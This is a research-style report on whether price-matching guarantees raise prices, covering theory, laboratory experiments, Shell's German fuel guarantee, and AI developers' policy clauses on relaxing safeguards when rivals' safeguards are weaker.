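Suppose claiming a match from Birch takes a few minutes, which every buyer values at 50 cents. If Ash cuts its price to $59, Birch's customers can pay the posted $60, claim the match at a total cost of $59.50 ($59 plus 50 cents of their time), or go to Ash and pay $59. They all go to Ash, which earns $1,599, the same as if Birch had no guarantee.

Hviid and Shaffer (1999), in *Hassle costs*, show that price-matching guarantees cannot raise prices at all when sellers are alike and claiming a match is even slightly inconvenient for buyers. They conclude that price matching can lead to monopoly pricing only if firms match automatically.

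The objection holds even if most buyers don't mind the trouble of claiming a match. If 90% of Birch's customers claim it and the other 10% switch to Ash, Ash sells 22.55 units at $59 and earns about $879, up from $800. If all of Birch's customers claimed the match, the price cut would lose Ash only 50 cents, so the cut pays if more than about one in 1,600 of them switch instead. The same reasoning applies at every shared price above $20. In *Hassle Costs, Price-Matching Guarantees and Price Competition*, Dugar and Sorensen (2006) tested this prediction in the laboratory by varying the share of buyers with a hassle cost.

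Sellers can reduce the hassle or compensate customers for it. Edlin and Emch mention television advertisements for the electronics chain Circuit City in which a small child claimed a match in seconds. Rasputin Records in Berkeley gave customers who used a competitor's coupon a free slice of pizza. If Birch gave each claimant something worth 50 cents, its customers would again have no reason to leave. Hviid and Shaffer's model rules out such compensation.

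Some British supermarkets compared prices for their customers. According to *The price-matching dilemma* (Constantinou and Bernhardt, 2018), Tesco collected competitors' prices every day and refunded the difference on branded goods at the checkout. Shoppers had to buy at least ten products and could get back no more than £20, but they didn't have to ask for the refund. The hassle of claiming a refund is therefore a serious problem for the theory in ordinary shops, but much less of one where the seller checks the prices.

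### Promises to beat a rival's price

A store can use a price-beating guarantee to undercut a rival that matches only posted prices, even while raising its own posted price. Such a guarantee can therefore fail to keep prices high, although it looks like a stronger deterrent than price matching because a rival that cuts its price would end up with the higher price.

Suppose Ash and Birch both post $60 and promise to match any lower posted price. Ash then raises its posted price to $61 and promises to beat any lower posted price by $1. Ash's customers can now point to Birch's $60 and pay $59. Birch's customers still pay $60 because they have no lower posted price to claim, so everyone goes to Ash.

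Birch can answer with a similar promise, so the stores soon compete again over what buyers actually pay. The economist Corts showed in 1995 that prices then return to the competitive level. *Effective price-matching* (Kaplan, 2000) concludes, as Doyle did, that monopoly pricing becomes possible again if stores can match effective prices, meaning the prices buyers pay after any discount.

Baake and Schwalbe (2013) review this literature in *Price Guarantees, Consumer Search, and Hassle Costs* and conclude that a price-beating promise may help to stabilize collusion if it refers to actual selling prices, but does not discourage price cuts if it refers to advertised ones. Real guarantees vary in which prices they cover. Best Buy refuses to match coupons and membership prices, so its competitors can use either to charge less without triggering a match. A store that promised to match actual selling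 prices would need proof of what a competitor's customers had paid, which is harder to get than an advertisement.

A promise to beat competitors' prices can also deter price cuts, as one would first expect. In 2013, the marketing chief of Asda, a British supermarket that promised to be 10% cheaper than its competitors, called the competitors' price matching "almost anti-competitive". Hviid (2013) agreed, but thought he was too quick to dismiss the same concern about Asda's own guarantee.

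Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives an example that supports Hviid's suspicion. Two online retailers would each charge $15 under ordinary competition. One then installs software that always undercuts the other by $3. The other retailer can't win customers by cutting its price, so it chooses the price that is most profitable when its rival always charges $3 less. The prices might end up at $20 and $17, both higher than before.

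In Corts's model, a store that promises to beat competitors' prices can take customers from a rival whose guarantee isn't triggered by that promise. In the Brookings example, the rule is always triggered, so the rival has no reason to start a price war.

### Sellers with unequal costs

Suppose Birch now pays $40 for each unit, while Ash still pays $20. Ash still earns $800 if the two share the market at $60. If Ash cuts its price to $39, Birch has to match it and loses $1 on every sale. Ash earns only about $580 while Birch honors the guarantee, but $1,159 once Birch withdraws the guarantee or stops selling the product. A patient store would therefore cut its price, even if buyers could claim matches without any trouble. If Birch's cost were below about $32, however, Ash would do better to leave the price at $60.

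Hviid and Shaffer found that when sellers are unequal, guarantees can support somewhat higher prices despite hassle costs, though those prices stay well below the level that would maximize joint profits.

Suppose two stores sell slightly different products and would charge $50 and $40 if neither had a guarantee. Buyers consider the trouble of claiming a match equivalent to losing $3. If the more expensive store offers a match, its customers will claim it, because the $10 they save outweighs the trouble. The cheaper store's low price now attracts fewer customers, so the store has reason to raise it until the gap is about $3. After that, nobody would claim, and the cheaper store could undercut freely again. If the trouble were equivalent to losing $12, nobody would claim the $10 saving, and the guarantee would have no effect.

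### Entry by new firms

Edlin and Emch showed that, under price matching, new firms can use up the profits without bringing down the price. In the example market, suppose each store costs $200 per period to run, plus $20 for each unit it sells, and any number of stores can open and offer guarantees. At a price of $60, the market brings in $1,600 above the unit costs, enough to cover the running costs of eight stores. Each sells five units and breaks even, because the $200 running cost adds $40 to the $20 cost of each unit.

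A ninth store would lose money, and cutting its price wouldn't help because the other eight would match it. The money that would have been monopoly profit has instead covered the cost of stores the market didn't need.

Edlin and Emch calculated how much this waste might matter in two American markets, air travel and wholesale gasoline, each with sales of roughly $70 billion. Replacing competition with a monopoly would cost society about $12 billion in either market, while replacing it with price matching would cost $16 billion in air travel and $30 billion in gasoline. The loss is larger in gasoline because fixed costs are low compared with the cost of the fuel. The model assumes that price matching works perfectly.

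A newcomer can still force prices down if the established stores' guarantees don't apply to it. Best Buy matches only the competitors it recognizes, so a new discount site could undercut it without triggering the guarantee. A newcomer with much lower costs could also do to the established stores what Ash did to Birch.

### Guarantees with other purposes

A store might offer a guarantee to price discriminate, which means charging different customers different prices for the same thing, rather than to influence its competitors. In a 1987 model by Png and Hirshleifer, "tourists" never shop around, while "locals" always take the best deal. A store with a guarantee can post a high price for the tourists and keep the locals, who ask for a match. Both groups end up paying more than they would without guarantees, so price matching hurts customers under this explanation as well as the collusive one.

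In *Optimal low-price guarantees with anchoring*, Hviid and Shaffer (2012) use price discrimination to explain why small shops match large chains. They count 21 firms with a single outlet and 12 local chains among 96 firms in a data set on low-price guarantees. A national chain that sets one price for the whole country is unlikely to care how a single shop responds.

Their inspiration was Ocado, a British online grocer that began matching Tesco's prices in March 2008. Ocado had about 70,000 orders a week, while Tesco served more than 20 million customers. The guarantee could hardly have deterred Tesco from cutting prices, but it let Ocado charge its price-conscious customers less than its other customers.

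Whether price discrimination is profitable depends on the customers. Sangari and Bansal (2026), in *Bundling and Price-Matching in Competitive Complementary Goods Markets*, model retailers that sell products in bundles. They find price matching unattractive when shoppers who compare stores are very sensitive to price and loyal customers are not. A retailer that matched prices would then give up too much of what its loyal customers were willing to pay.

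Shoppers who can't easily compare prices might also take a guarantee as a sign that a store's prices are low. A store that charges $50 while its competitors charge $60 risks little by promising to match them. If one of the $60 stores made the same promise, it would owe $10 to every customer who knew about the cheaper store.

In *Price-Matching Guarantees* (Moorthy and Winter, 2006), stores offer to match prices to signal that their own are low. Baake and Schwalbe explain that this works if the stores' costs differ significantly and enough buyers already know the prices. Signalling can't explain why Ocado matched Tesco's prices, because shoppers knew Ocado was more expensive.

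### Guarantees that make competition fiercer

Real customers do claim price matches, although in the simple theory nobody ever does because the stores all charge the same price. Hviid and Shaffer report that Tesco once promised to refund double the difference, and dropped the offer after two months because so many people used it.

In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Competitive Price-Matching Guarantees* (2001), Chen, Narasimhan and Zhang object that the theory also does not allow for sale prices, which are common in shops. They add to the model a group of customers who prefer one store but will look up a competitor's price if their preferred store promises to match it.

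Suppose Ash has 100 loyal customers who pay $60, and Birch holds a sale at $45. Ash could charge $44 to win the bargain hunters, who buy wherever the price is lowest. Without a guarantee, Ash would lose $16 on each loyal customer, or $1,600. Now suppose Ash has a guarantee, and 40 of the loyal customers are already using it to pay $45. Ash would lose $1 on each of those 40 and $16 on each of the other 60, or $1,000. Because the guarantee reduces this loss, it makes Ash more willing to cut its price.

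Chen and colleagues find that this effect can outweigh the deterrent effect, so that average prices and profits are lower when all stores match prices than when none are allowed to. They also note that two chains often cited as examples of collusive price matching, Crazy Eddie and Nobody Beats the Wiz, went bankrupt or filed for bankruptcy protection. This is weak evidence because a retailer can fail for many other reasons.

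Constantinou and Bernhardt reach a similar result for stores that sell many goods. Each of their two stores sells the same two branded products, plus a cheaper generic version of one of them. Generics are more profitable, so each store overprices the brand that competes with its own generic to steer customers toward the generic. The stores have different generics, so they overprice different brands.

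Customers in this model see prices only after they arrive, but they know beforehand which store has a guarantee. A store that promises to match brand prices can no longer overprice, and it then has to cut the price of its generic as well to keep it attractive. It earns less from each customer but draws more of them. The outcome depends on how easily customers can travel:

- If travel is cheap, each store does better by matching whatever the other does, and both end up with lower profits than if neither matched. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
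- If travel is moderately expensive, a store wants to match only if it expects the other to. Both matching and neither matching are equilibria.
- If travel is very expensive, neither store matches.

Constantinou and Bernhardt had in mind the long price war after Tesco, Sainsbury's and Waitrose adopted price-matching guarantees. Profits and share prices fell sharply, though Constantinou and Bernhardt acknowledge that low-cost competitors were also entering the market.

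In their model, shoppers don't see prices before choosing a store. Neither store can win customers by undercutting the other, which is what price matching was supposed to prevent, so both charge high prices even without a guarantee. Matching then has little room to push prices higher. The model suits a supermarket with thousands of products better than a market for one expensive item whose price buyers look up first.

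Baake and Schwalbe conclude that the theoretical work still suggests price-matching guarantees are mainly harmful, with some exceptions. In their own model, guarantees leave prices unchanged if claiming a match is a lot of trouble, searching for prices is easy and few buyers are uninformed. When searching is hard enough, two stores with guarantees can raise their profits by alternating between a high regular price and a sale price.

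### Matching by algorithm

Software can match a price within seconds, without waiting for a customer to ask. This removes hassle costs and almost all of the matching lag, and recent models suggest automatic matching makes high prices considerably more likely.

In *Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2022) study two sellers whose programs respond to each other's prices. Each seller can revise its program only occasionally, and can quickly work out how the other's program behaves. The simplest version of the model has only two prices, high and low.

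Suppose Ash's program always charges the low price. Birch could do the same, but it does better with a program that copies Ash. Prices stay low until Ash can next revise its program. Ash can then switch to the high price and copy Birch from then on, knowing that Birch will match the increase at once. Both stores stay at the high price after that. For standard kinds of demand, this is the only equilibrium outcome. With ordinary guarantees, Ash and Birch could also have remained at $20.

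A pricing algorithm at just one firm may be enough to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) models two firms, one with an algorithm and one that maximizes its current profit. If the algorithm matches instantly and the firms are otherwise alike, the collusive price is the only outcome. The slower firm is in effect choosing a price for both, so it chooses the one that earns them the most. A guarantee from Birch alone didn't achieve this, because Ash could expect Birch to undercut it. The algorithm commits its owner to matching rather than undercutting. Prices are lower if the algorithm reacts more slowly.

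Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) are less definite in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. They modeled the kind of software that small online sellers use, in which the seller sets one rule for when it has the lower price and another for when it doesn't. In their game, two sellers compete for 50 periods at prices from 2 to 10. The researchers computed the profits from every pairing of 67,068 possible strategies.

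The top price is an equilibrium if both sellers keep their price while they are winning sales and match the competitor when they are not. Each then expects to earn 5 per period, compared with 1 at the lowest price. But every other price from 2 to 9 can be an equilibrium too. These sellers choose their strategies once, at the same time, so neither can lead the other upward as Ash led Birch in Lamba and Zhuk's model. (When people played the game, prices were highest if the software recommended a matching strategy and offered it at one click.)

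*Price–Matching Guarantees in the Age of Algorithms* (Robbiano, 2025) combines guarantees with software that tracks competitors' prices. It finds that sellers collude when their costs are equal and price discriminate when they aren't. But the guarantee contributes little to the collusion. Prices stay high because any cut would bring a permanent return to competitive pricing, and sellers could make that threat without a guarantee.

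### What the collusive result needs

For price matching to keep both prices and profits close to the monopoly level, these conditions have to hold, at least approximately:

- The match is prompt. Otherwise a seller that cuts its price can earn more before the response than it loses afterwards.
- The match is complete. It covers the whole price cut for every customer who might switch, including cuts made through coupons or price-beating offers.
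- The match is costless to the buyer, because the seller applies it automatically or pays for the trouble.
- The match is verifiable. The seller can confirm what its competitor really charges, and that the item is the same.
- The sellers are similar, so that none of them would gain by driving the price below another's costs. Each of them also has to be committed to matching, unless one can respond almost instantly.
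- New firms can't easily enter. If they can, the price may stay high, but the profits that made it worth defending will disappear.

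## Do price-matching promises raise prices in experiments and in real markets?

Economists have tested the theory in laboratory experiments and in real markets. In the experiments, students play the sellers, and the experimenter sets the costs, the buyers and the rules for matching. In real markets, economists can observe the prices that shops charged, but have to estimate what those prices would have been without the guarantee. The laboratory results are much clearer, but they come from markets designed to fit the theory's assumptions.

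### Laboratory markets with similar sellers

Even when matching works perfectly, the theory allows Ash and Birch to share any price from $20 to $60. Dugar (2007), in *Price-Matching Guarantees and Equilibrium Selection in a Homogenous Product Market*, tested which price sellers of identical goods would choose in this position. The guarantees helped the sellers collude, so the high price can arise in experiments as well as in theory.

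Pate and Datta (2006), in *An Experimental Examination of Competitor-Based Price Matching Guarantees*, ran 26 sessions with 208 students at Purdue University. Each market had two sellers and ten computerized buyers. Each buyer would pay up to $10 for one unit and always chose the cheaper seller. Prices were in experimental dollars, worth about two US cents each. In some phases, sellers could offer a price-matching guarantee, which the computer applied automatically. Each seller faced a new rival every four periods.

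In eight sessions, each unit cost both sellers $5, so $5 was the competitive price. Four of these sessions introduced guarantees partway through and later removed them. Prices in those four averaged between $5.49 and $5.86 at first, rose to $9.98 or more with guarantees, and fell back to between $6.01 and $7.72 without them. Across all eight sessions, guarantees raised the average price by $3.78, about three-quarters of the gap between $5 and $10. Sellers chose to offer a guarantee 94% of the time.

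The phases without guarantees are also relevant to AI developers. Students could match a rival's price cut in the next period, but had not promised to. This freedom did little to keep prices up, and they fell over the four periods each pair spent together. AI developers will face each other for much longer, which may make them more cautious, but the result still suggests that the freedom to match is a much weaker deterrent than a binding promise.

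Pate and Datta describe an experiment by Fatás and Mañez in which guarantees also raised prices when two sellers' products were similar but not identical. Prices rose whether the experimenters imposed matching or let the sellers choose it. With such products, a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers, so there is less undercutting to prevent. However, the students acting as sellers had no information about demand, so they had to learn by trial and error what a price would earn them.

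### Sellers with unequal costs

Pate and Datta gave one seller a cost advantage in the other 18 sessions. When the costs were $2 and $5, the lower-cost seller could earn $40 by sharing the market at $10, or $29.90 by charging $4.99 and taking every buyer, so it had good reason to keep the price high. When the costs were $2 and $8, it could earn $59.90 by charging $7.99, so the theory predicts that it would undercut and that guarantees would make no difference.

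The table gives the lowest and highest average prices from the different phases of 24 sessions:

| Sellers' costs | Competitive price | Average prices without guarantees | Average prices with guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | $5.00 | $5.49 to $7.72 | $8.30 to $10.00 |
| $2 and $5 | $4.99 | $4.41 to $5.65 | $6.54 to $9.92 |
| $2 and $8 | $7.99 | $7.23 to $8.03 | $7.23 to $9.80 |

With the smaller cost difference, prices rose more slowly than when sellers had equal costs, and often did not reach $10. With the larger difference, guarantees raised prices in nine of ten sessions, contrary to the prediction, but the average price stayed closer to $7.99 than to $10.

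One reason is that the high-cost sellers offered guarantees about half the time, even though matching a price of $7.99 meant selling at a loss. A seller might accept that loss to persuade its rival to raise the price in the remaining periods. When sellers could change their guarantee every period, which removed this motive, the high-cost sellers still offered guarantees 37% of the time. Some students may have misjudged what a guarantee would cost them.

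### Hassle costs and incomplete matching

Dugar and Sorensen tested the objection that even a few buyers who find claiming a match a hassle can restore competition. They set up four markets with different shares of such buyers, and each market operated only once. In theory, all four should have reached the competitive price, but prices differed significantly between them. Pate and Datta take the experiment as support for the collusive theory only where buyers have no hassle costs. Hassle therefore weakens the effect of guarantees on prices in practice, though apparently not in the all-or-nothing way the theory predicts.

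A guarantee can also work if it leaves a small price difference between the sellers. Pollak (2017), in *Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, studied a promise to charge no more than a rival's price plus a fixed markup. The experiment had 180 participants, all students at the University of Cologne. Two sellers stood at opposite ends of an imaginary road, and 100 buyers who disliked traveling were spread along it. The first seller posted a price, and the second saw it before choosing its own. Only the first seller ever had a guarantee.

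| First seller's promise | First seller's average price | Second seller's average price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 69 |
| Match to within 2 | 179 | 177 |
| Match to within 33 | 74 | 63 |

The competitive prices were 52.50 for the first seller and 43.75 for the second, and a monopolist would have charged 182.50. With a markup of 2, the second seller could win only about 53 of the 100 buyers, so it gained little by cutting its price further. With a markup of 33, it could win about 97 before reaching the limit of the guarantee, so the first seller had nothing to gain from posting a high price.

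One guarantee was enough here, unlike in the example of Ash and Birch, because the first seller couldn't undercut in return. The second seller always set its price last, and the guarantee removed its reason to undercut the first seller.

Without a guarantee, the first seller still sometimes tried to lead prices upward. Students in that role posted a price above 180 in 76 of 450 rounds, and in 39 of those the second seller undercut them so far that they sold nothing.

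The effect of price matching also depends on how firms compete. In *Output Decisions and Price Matching*, firms choose output and price at the same time. With a matching option, theory predicts the Cournot price (about $46.67 in the Ash and Birch example) rather than the monopoly price, and the experiment confirmed this. Matching even benefited consumers when there were many firms.

### What the laboratory leaves out

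These experiments are good evidence that guarantees can cause high prices, because the experimenter can add or remove a guarantee and change nothing else. They are much weaker evidence about what happens in shops. The students in Pate and Datta's experiment earned about $22 for 90 minutes' work, knew each other's costs, and sold to computerized buyers who always noticed the lowest price. No new seller could enter the market. Offering a guarantee was also one of the few choices on the screen, which may have encouraged students to offer one.

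Most of the laboratory markets had two sellers, and both usually offered a guarantee when they could. Trost (2021), in *The Collusive Efficacy of Competition Clauses in Bertrand Markets with Capacity-Constrained Retailers*, points out that in real markets only a few retailers usually offer one. His model suggests that a few can be enough to raise prices if sellers compete repeatedly, hassle costs are small and sellers are neither too short-sighted nor too far-sighted. The two-seller experiments don't test this theoretical result.

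### Supermarkets, tires and American retailers

Real sellers choose whether to offer price-matching guarantees, so the effects are hard to measure. A chain might introduce a guarantee when it expects a price war or already plans to raise prices, or because shoppers like guarantees. In three experiments, *Failing to Suspect Collusion in Price-Matching Guarantees* found that consumers showed little or no suspicion of collusion and preferred markets where sellers offered guarantees.

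Hess and Gerstner (1991) dealt with part of this problem by comparing products within the same shops. According to Pollak, they followed five supermarket chains in North Carolina in the mid-1980s. One chain promised to match prices on certain goods, and the others then made similar promises. Prices of the covered goods rose significantly compared with those of other goods and became almost identical across the chains.

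This comparison accounts for anything that raised all grocery prices, such as higher wages, but not for how the chains chose which goods to cover. If they chose goods whose prices they already meant to raise, the guarantee would appear to have caused the increase. The chains could also have cut prices on the other goods, which would exaggerate the difference.

The evidence from tire retailers is more mixed. In a 1999 study, Arbatskaya, Hviid and Shaffer found that advertised prices tended to be higher where a larger share of sellers had low-price guarantees. But Pate and Datta report that sellers with guarantees did not advertise significantly different prices from sellers without them.

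These two findings are compatible. If a guarantee discourages rivals from cutting prices, it should raise prices at their shops too, so comparing sellers within a market would miss the effect. But guarantees may also be more common in places where tires are expensive for some other reason.

The same three economists later examined more than 500 guarantees in newspaper advertisements. About 44% of the price-matching guarantees appeared inconsistent with a collusive purpose. Pollak reports that only about 10% of the price-beating guarantees fitted the collusive explanation. A guarantee can fit this explanation without having raised prices, so the study is better evidence of which guarantees deserve suspicion than of how much they cost buyers.

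In *Measuring the competition effects of price-matching guarantees*, Mamadehussene tried to separate two opposing effects of the guarantees in the tire market. They give rivals less reason to undercut, but they also make stores compete harder for shoppers who compare prices. He estimated a model of the market from tire prices and used it to calculate what would happen without guarantees. He found that the first effect was stronger. This result depends on how well the model represents tire buyers and sellers, since nobody observed the same market without guarantees.

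*Price Matching Guarantees and Collusion* (Cabral, Duerr and colleagues, 2021) reports two further studies with opposite results. Zhuo (2017) found a 6% price increase after two American retailers introduced price matching, while Mañez (2006) found that a British supermarket's price-beating guarantee lowered prices in the mid-1990s. Mañez compared three supermarkets in one part of Coventry, so local competition could have affected the result considerably.

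### Shell's guarantee in Germany

The most detailed evidence comes from German gas stations. On May 27, 2015, Shell promised members of its free loyalty club that they would pay no more than 2 cents a liter above the lowest price at a set of nearby stations. Shell checked the prices and applied the reduction automatically. It could do this because German stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013.

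German stations change their prices several times a day. Until that summer, prices usually fell from the morning until the early evening. On June 24, many stations belonging to Aral, the other leading chain, raised their prices by 3 cents just after noon. In the region that Cabral and colleagues studied, 168 of Shell's 189 stations followed within three hours. Both chains began raising prices this way every day, and over the next few weeks most other stations joined in, usually at about 12:30.

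Cabral and colleagues argue that Shell's guarantee made it easier to start this pattern because it reduced what a station could gain by refusing to join. Suppose Shell and one rival serve 200 drivers, who each buy one liter. Each station has 50 loyal customers, and the other 100 drivers go wherever the price is lower. Each station earns 5 cents a liter at the high price and 4 cents at the low price.

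If Shell raises its price and the rival doesn't, the rival sells 150 liters and earns 600 cents. It would earn only 500 if it raised its price too, so it has reason not to. Suppose instead that half of all drivers belong to Shell's club. Of the 50 price-conscious drivers who would buy from Shell at equal prices, 25 stay and pay the rival's price. The rival then sells 125 liters and earns 500 cents, the same as if it raised its price too.

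For simplicity, the example ignores the 2-cent markup. Here the guarantee helps sellers reach a high price, whereas in the usual argument it protects a high price they have already reached. This is similar to Salop's point that a seller with a guarantee can raise its price first without losing its customers.

Cabral and colleagues tested this idea by checking whether stations near a Shell were more likely to adopt the midday increase. They assumed that more of these stations' customers would belong to the club. They used about 58,000 daily observations, excluding Shell's own stations. Among stations whose prices Shell promised to match, a station roughly 1.1 kilometers closer to a Shell was 5.4 percentage points more likely to have a midday increase.

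Stations near a Shell might have raised their prices simply because a close competitor had. To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis using distance to the nearest Aral, which led the increases but had no guarantee, and found no significant effect of the same kind. There were also no midday increases in the same period of 2014, so the pattern was not seasonal.

At 1:30 p.m., the average station charged about 2 cents a liter more than before the midday increases began. This was a little over 1% of the pump price, but a larger share of the station's margin, which is low on gasoline. Over the rest of the day, the increase averaged about 1 cent, and prices before noon may have fallen slightly.

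Some doubt remains about how much of this the guarantee caused. Distance only roughly indicates club membership, and Shell chose which stations to match. Cabral and colleagues corrected for that choice statistically, but their correction relies on assumptions about unmeasured differences between stations. Aral and Shell might also have tried midday increases without a guarantee, though perhaps fewer others would have followed.

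Other researchers found price increases of similar size. Wilhelm (2016) estimated that prices rose by 1.68 cents a liter after the guarantee, and Dewenter and Schwalbe (2015) estimated that prices at Shell's own stations rose by 2.4 to 2.8 cents.

### Why the results differ

HEM, a smaller German chain, introduced its own guarantee eight weeks before Shell did. Pollak reports that Dewenter and Schwalbe found no significant effect on HEM's prices and suspected that the hassle of claiming the lower price was the reason. HEM's customers had to find a lower price in an app, create a bar code that expired after 30 minutes and show it to the cashier. Shell's customers had to do nothing after joining the club.

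This is the best real-world evidence that hassle costs matter, but the two chains also differed in size. HEM had only about 4% of the market, so most rivals had little reason to care how it would respond to a price cut, while Shell was one of the two largest chains. The difference in results could come from size, hassle, or both. Cabral and colleagues in fact describe HEM's procedure as relatively free of hassle compared with other guarantees.

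Hassle may also matter less where sellers set prices one after another. Hviid and Shaffer showed that even a little hassle stops a guarantee from raising prices, but they assumed that sellers set prices at the same time. *Price-Matching Guarantees of Price Leaders* (Trost, 2016) shows that when one seller sets its price first, a guarantee can still raise prices if the hassle is below a certain level. This fits gas stations, where a leading chain changes its price first and others respond within hours.

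It would help to know how many customers claim matches, but in 2012 Hviid and Shaffer knew of no systematic evidence on this. They mention that the British department store John Lewis stopped matching online-only retailers because the cost had become prohibitive. Even good figures would be hard to interpret. Many claims would at least show that rivals were still undercutting, but few claims could mean either that a guarantee has kept rivals from cutting their prices or that customers can't be bothered to use it.

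Whether sellers promise to match rivals' prices or to beat them explains some of the remaining differences. Mañez studied a promise to beat rivals' prices, and Pollak notes that a 2005 experiment by Fatás and colleagues found no evidence that such promises lead to collusion. But Pate and Datta cite work by Liu in which higher electronics prices were more consistent with price-beating guarantees than with price-matching ones.

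Price matching may raise or lower prices even within one type of shop. Constantinou and Bernhardt explain how it can lower prices at supermarkets that sell generic goods alongside brands, but Hess and Gerstner found that it raised prices at supermarkets in North Carolina. The competing chains there had all adopted similar promises, which the basic theory requires for collusion, and this may matter more than what they sold.

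### How often and how strongly does matching raise prices?

In laboratory experiments where sellers are alike, compete only on price and match automatically, price-matching guarantees nearly always raise prices, usually most of the way to the monopoly level. Deck and Wilson (2003) also found that automated matching produced higher prices than automated undercutting.

Most of the studies of real markets described here found higher prices, but the increases were much smaller than in the experiments. They range from about 1% or 2% for German gasoline to 6% for the American retailers, and none of these studies shows a guarantee bringing a whole market close to the monopoly price. HEM's guarantee had no measurable effect, and prices in Coventry fell. Researchers tend to study guarantees that already look suspicious, so the share of studies that find an increase probably overstates how often ordinary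 guarantees cause one.

The most plausible estimate is that an automatic guarantee from a leading seller raises prices by a few percent where rivals sell the same product and can see each other's prices. Most of the evidence for this comes from one chain in one country. A small seller's guarantee probably has little effect on its rivals' prices if customers must claim it.

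## What have AI developers promised to do when rivals' safeguards differ, and what have they done?

Any German gas station could predict how Shell would respond to being undercut, because Shell had fixed its response in advance. AI developers' rules about each other's safeguards are much vaguer. They leave most of the judgment to the developer, and developers keep rewriting them.

### Permission to go lower

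Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments that tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic repeated its promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

That version also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This exception stood until Anthropic replaced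 the policy in February 2026.

Google DeepMind's version was much broader. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its safety framework might depend on whether other organizations across the field adopted similar ones. Read literally, this let the company drop any protocol because others had not followed, even if no rival had built anything dangerous. It removed the sentence that September.

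OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most detailed. Before using it, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It can then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
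- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk | Other organizations do not adopt similar protocols | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
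| Public statement | Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk from AI | None required | OpenAI acknowledges the change |
| Lower limit | None stated | None stated | More protective than the rival |

Suppose a competitor released a model that could help people make biological weapons, with a filter that stopped half of dangerous requests. If OpenAI's own filter stopped 99%, the third condition would allow OpenAI to weaken it to 80%, or even 51%. The first condition might not allow this, since some people refused by OpenAI's model would not have found the competitor's. Shell's promise had a similar gap, fixed at 2 cents, but OpenAI has not specified how much more protective its safeguards would remain.

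Rivals' safeguards also matter under the framework before anyone considers lowering a requirement. A committee called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards planned for a model are sufficient. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it assesses by reviewing other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them.

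The three conditions don't apply to this judgment. If the committee accepted a weaker filter because a rival's model was already unguarded, OpenAI would have matched downward without lowering any existing requirement, so it would have no change to acknowledge. The framework does not specify whether a high baseline should make the committee more lenient or stricter. Outsiders might still find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying major models and information about the safeguards on its more dangerous ones, though it can redact these disclosures.

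### Does OpenAI's clause still apply?

OpenAI is rewriting the framework that contains the clause on rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite had started because the company's models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI wrote in a post that day that it needed a broader approach, covering training as well as deployment. It did not mention the clause in the post.

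The rewrite was still under way on September 28, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its practices. The company appears not to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the April 2025 clause probably still applies.

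OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the earlier framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the new document.

In April 2025, OpenAI had no model with Critical capability and wrote that it expected to update its framework before it had one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI judged Astra, the first model to reach that level, under the existing framework. The framework's clause on rivals also covers Critical systems, so OpenAI can adjust the safeguards for its most dangerous models under wording it had expected to revisit first.

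### Why Anthropic changed its policy in 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 policy lists two sets of safeguards. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic does not promise to do it alone.

For the less advanced dangers, Anthropic's own plans are similar to the industry-wide recommendations. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic would maintain or improve its existing protections, and it expects these to satisfy the industry-wide recommendation.

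The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is wider for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that using or stealing it would not make even teams backed by the most powerful states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research and comprehensive records of its AI development. It broadly expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

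Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no developer can get the result they all want by acting alone, because the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused to build safeguards and others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

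In its announcement, Anthropic also gave as a reason that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. That made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Anthropic added that the American government had moved slowly on AI safety.

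Some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described RAND's highest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its old promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

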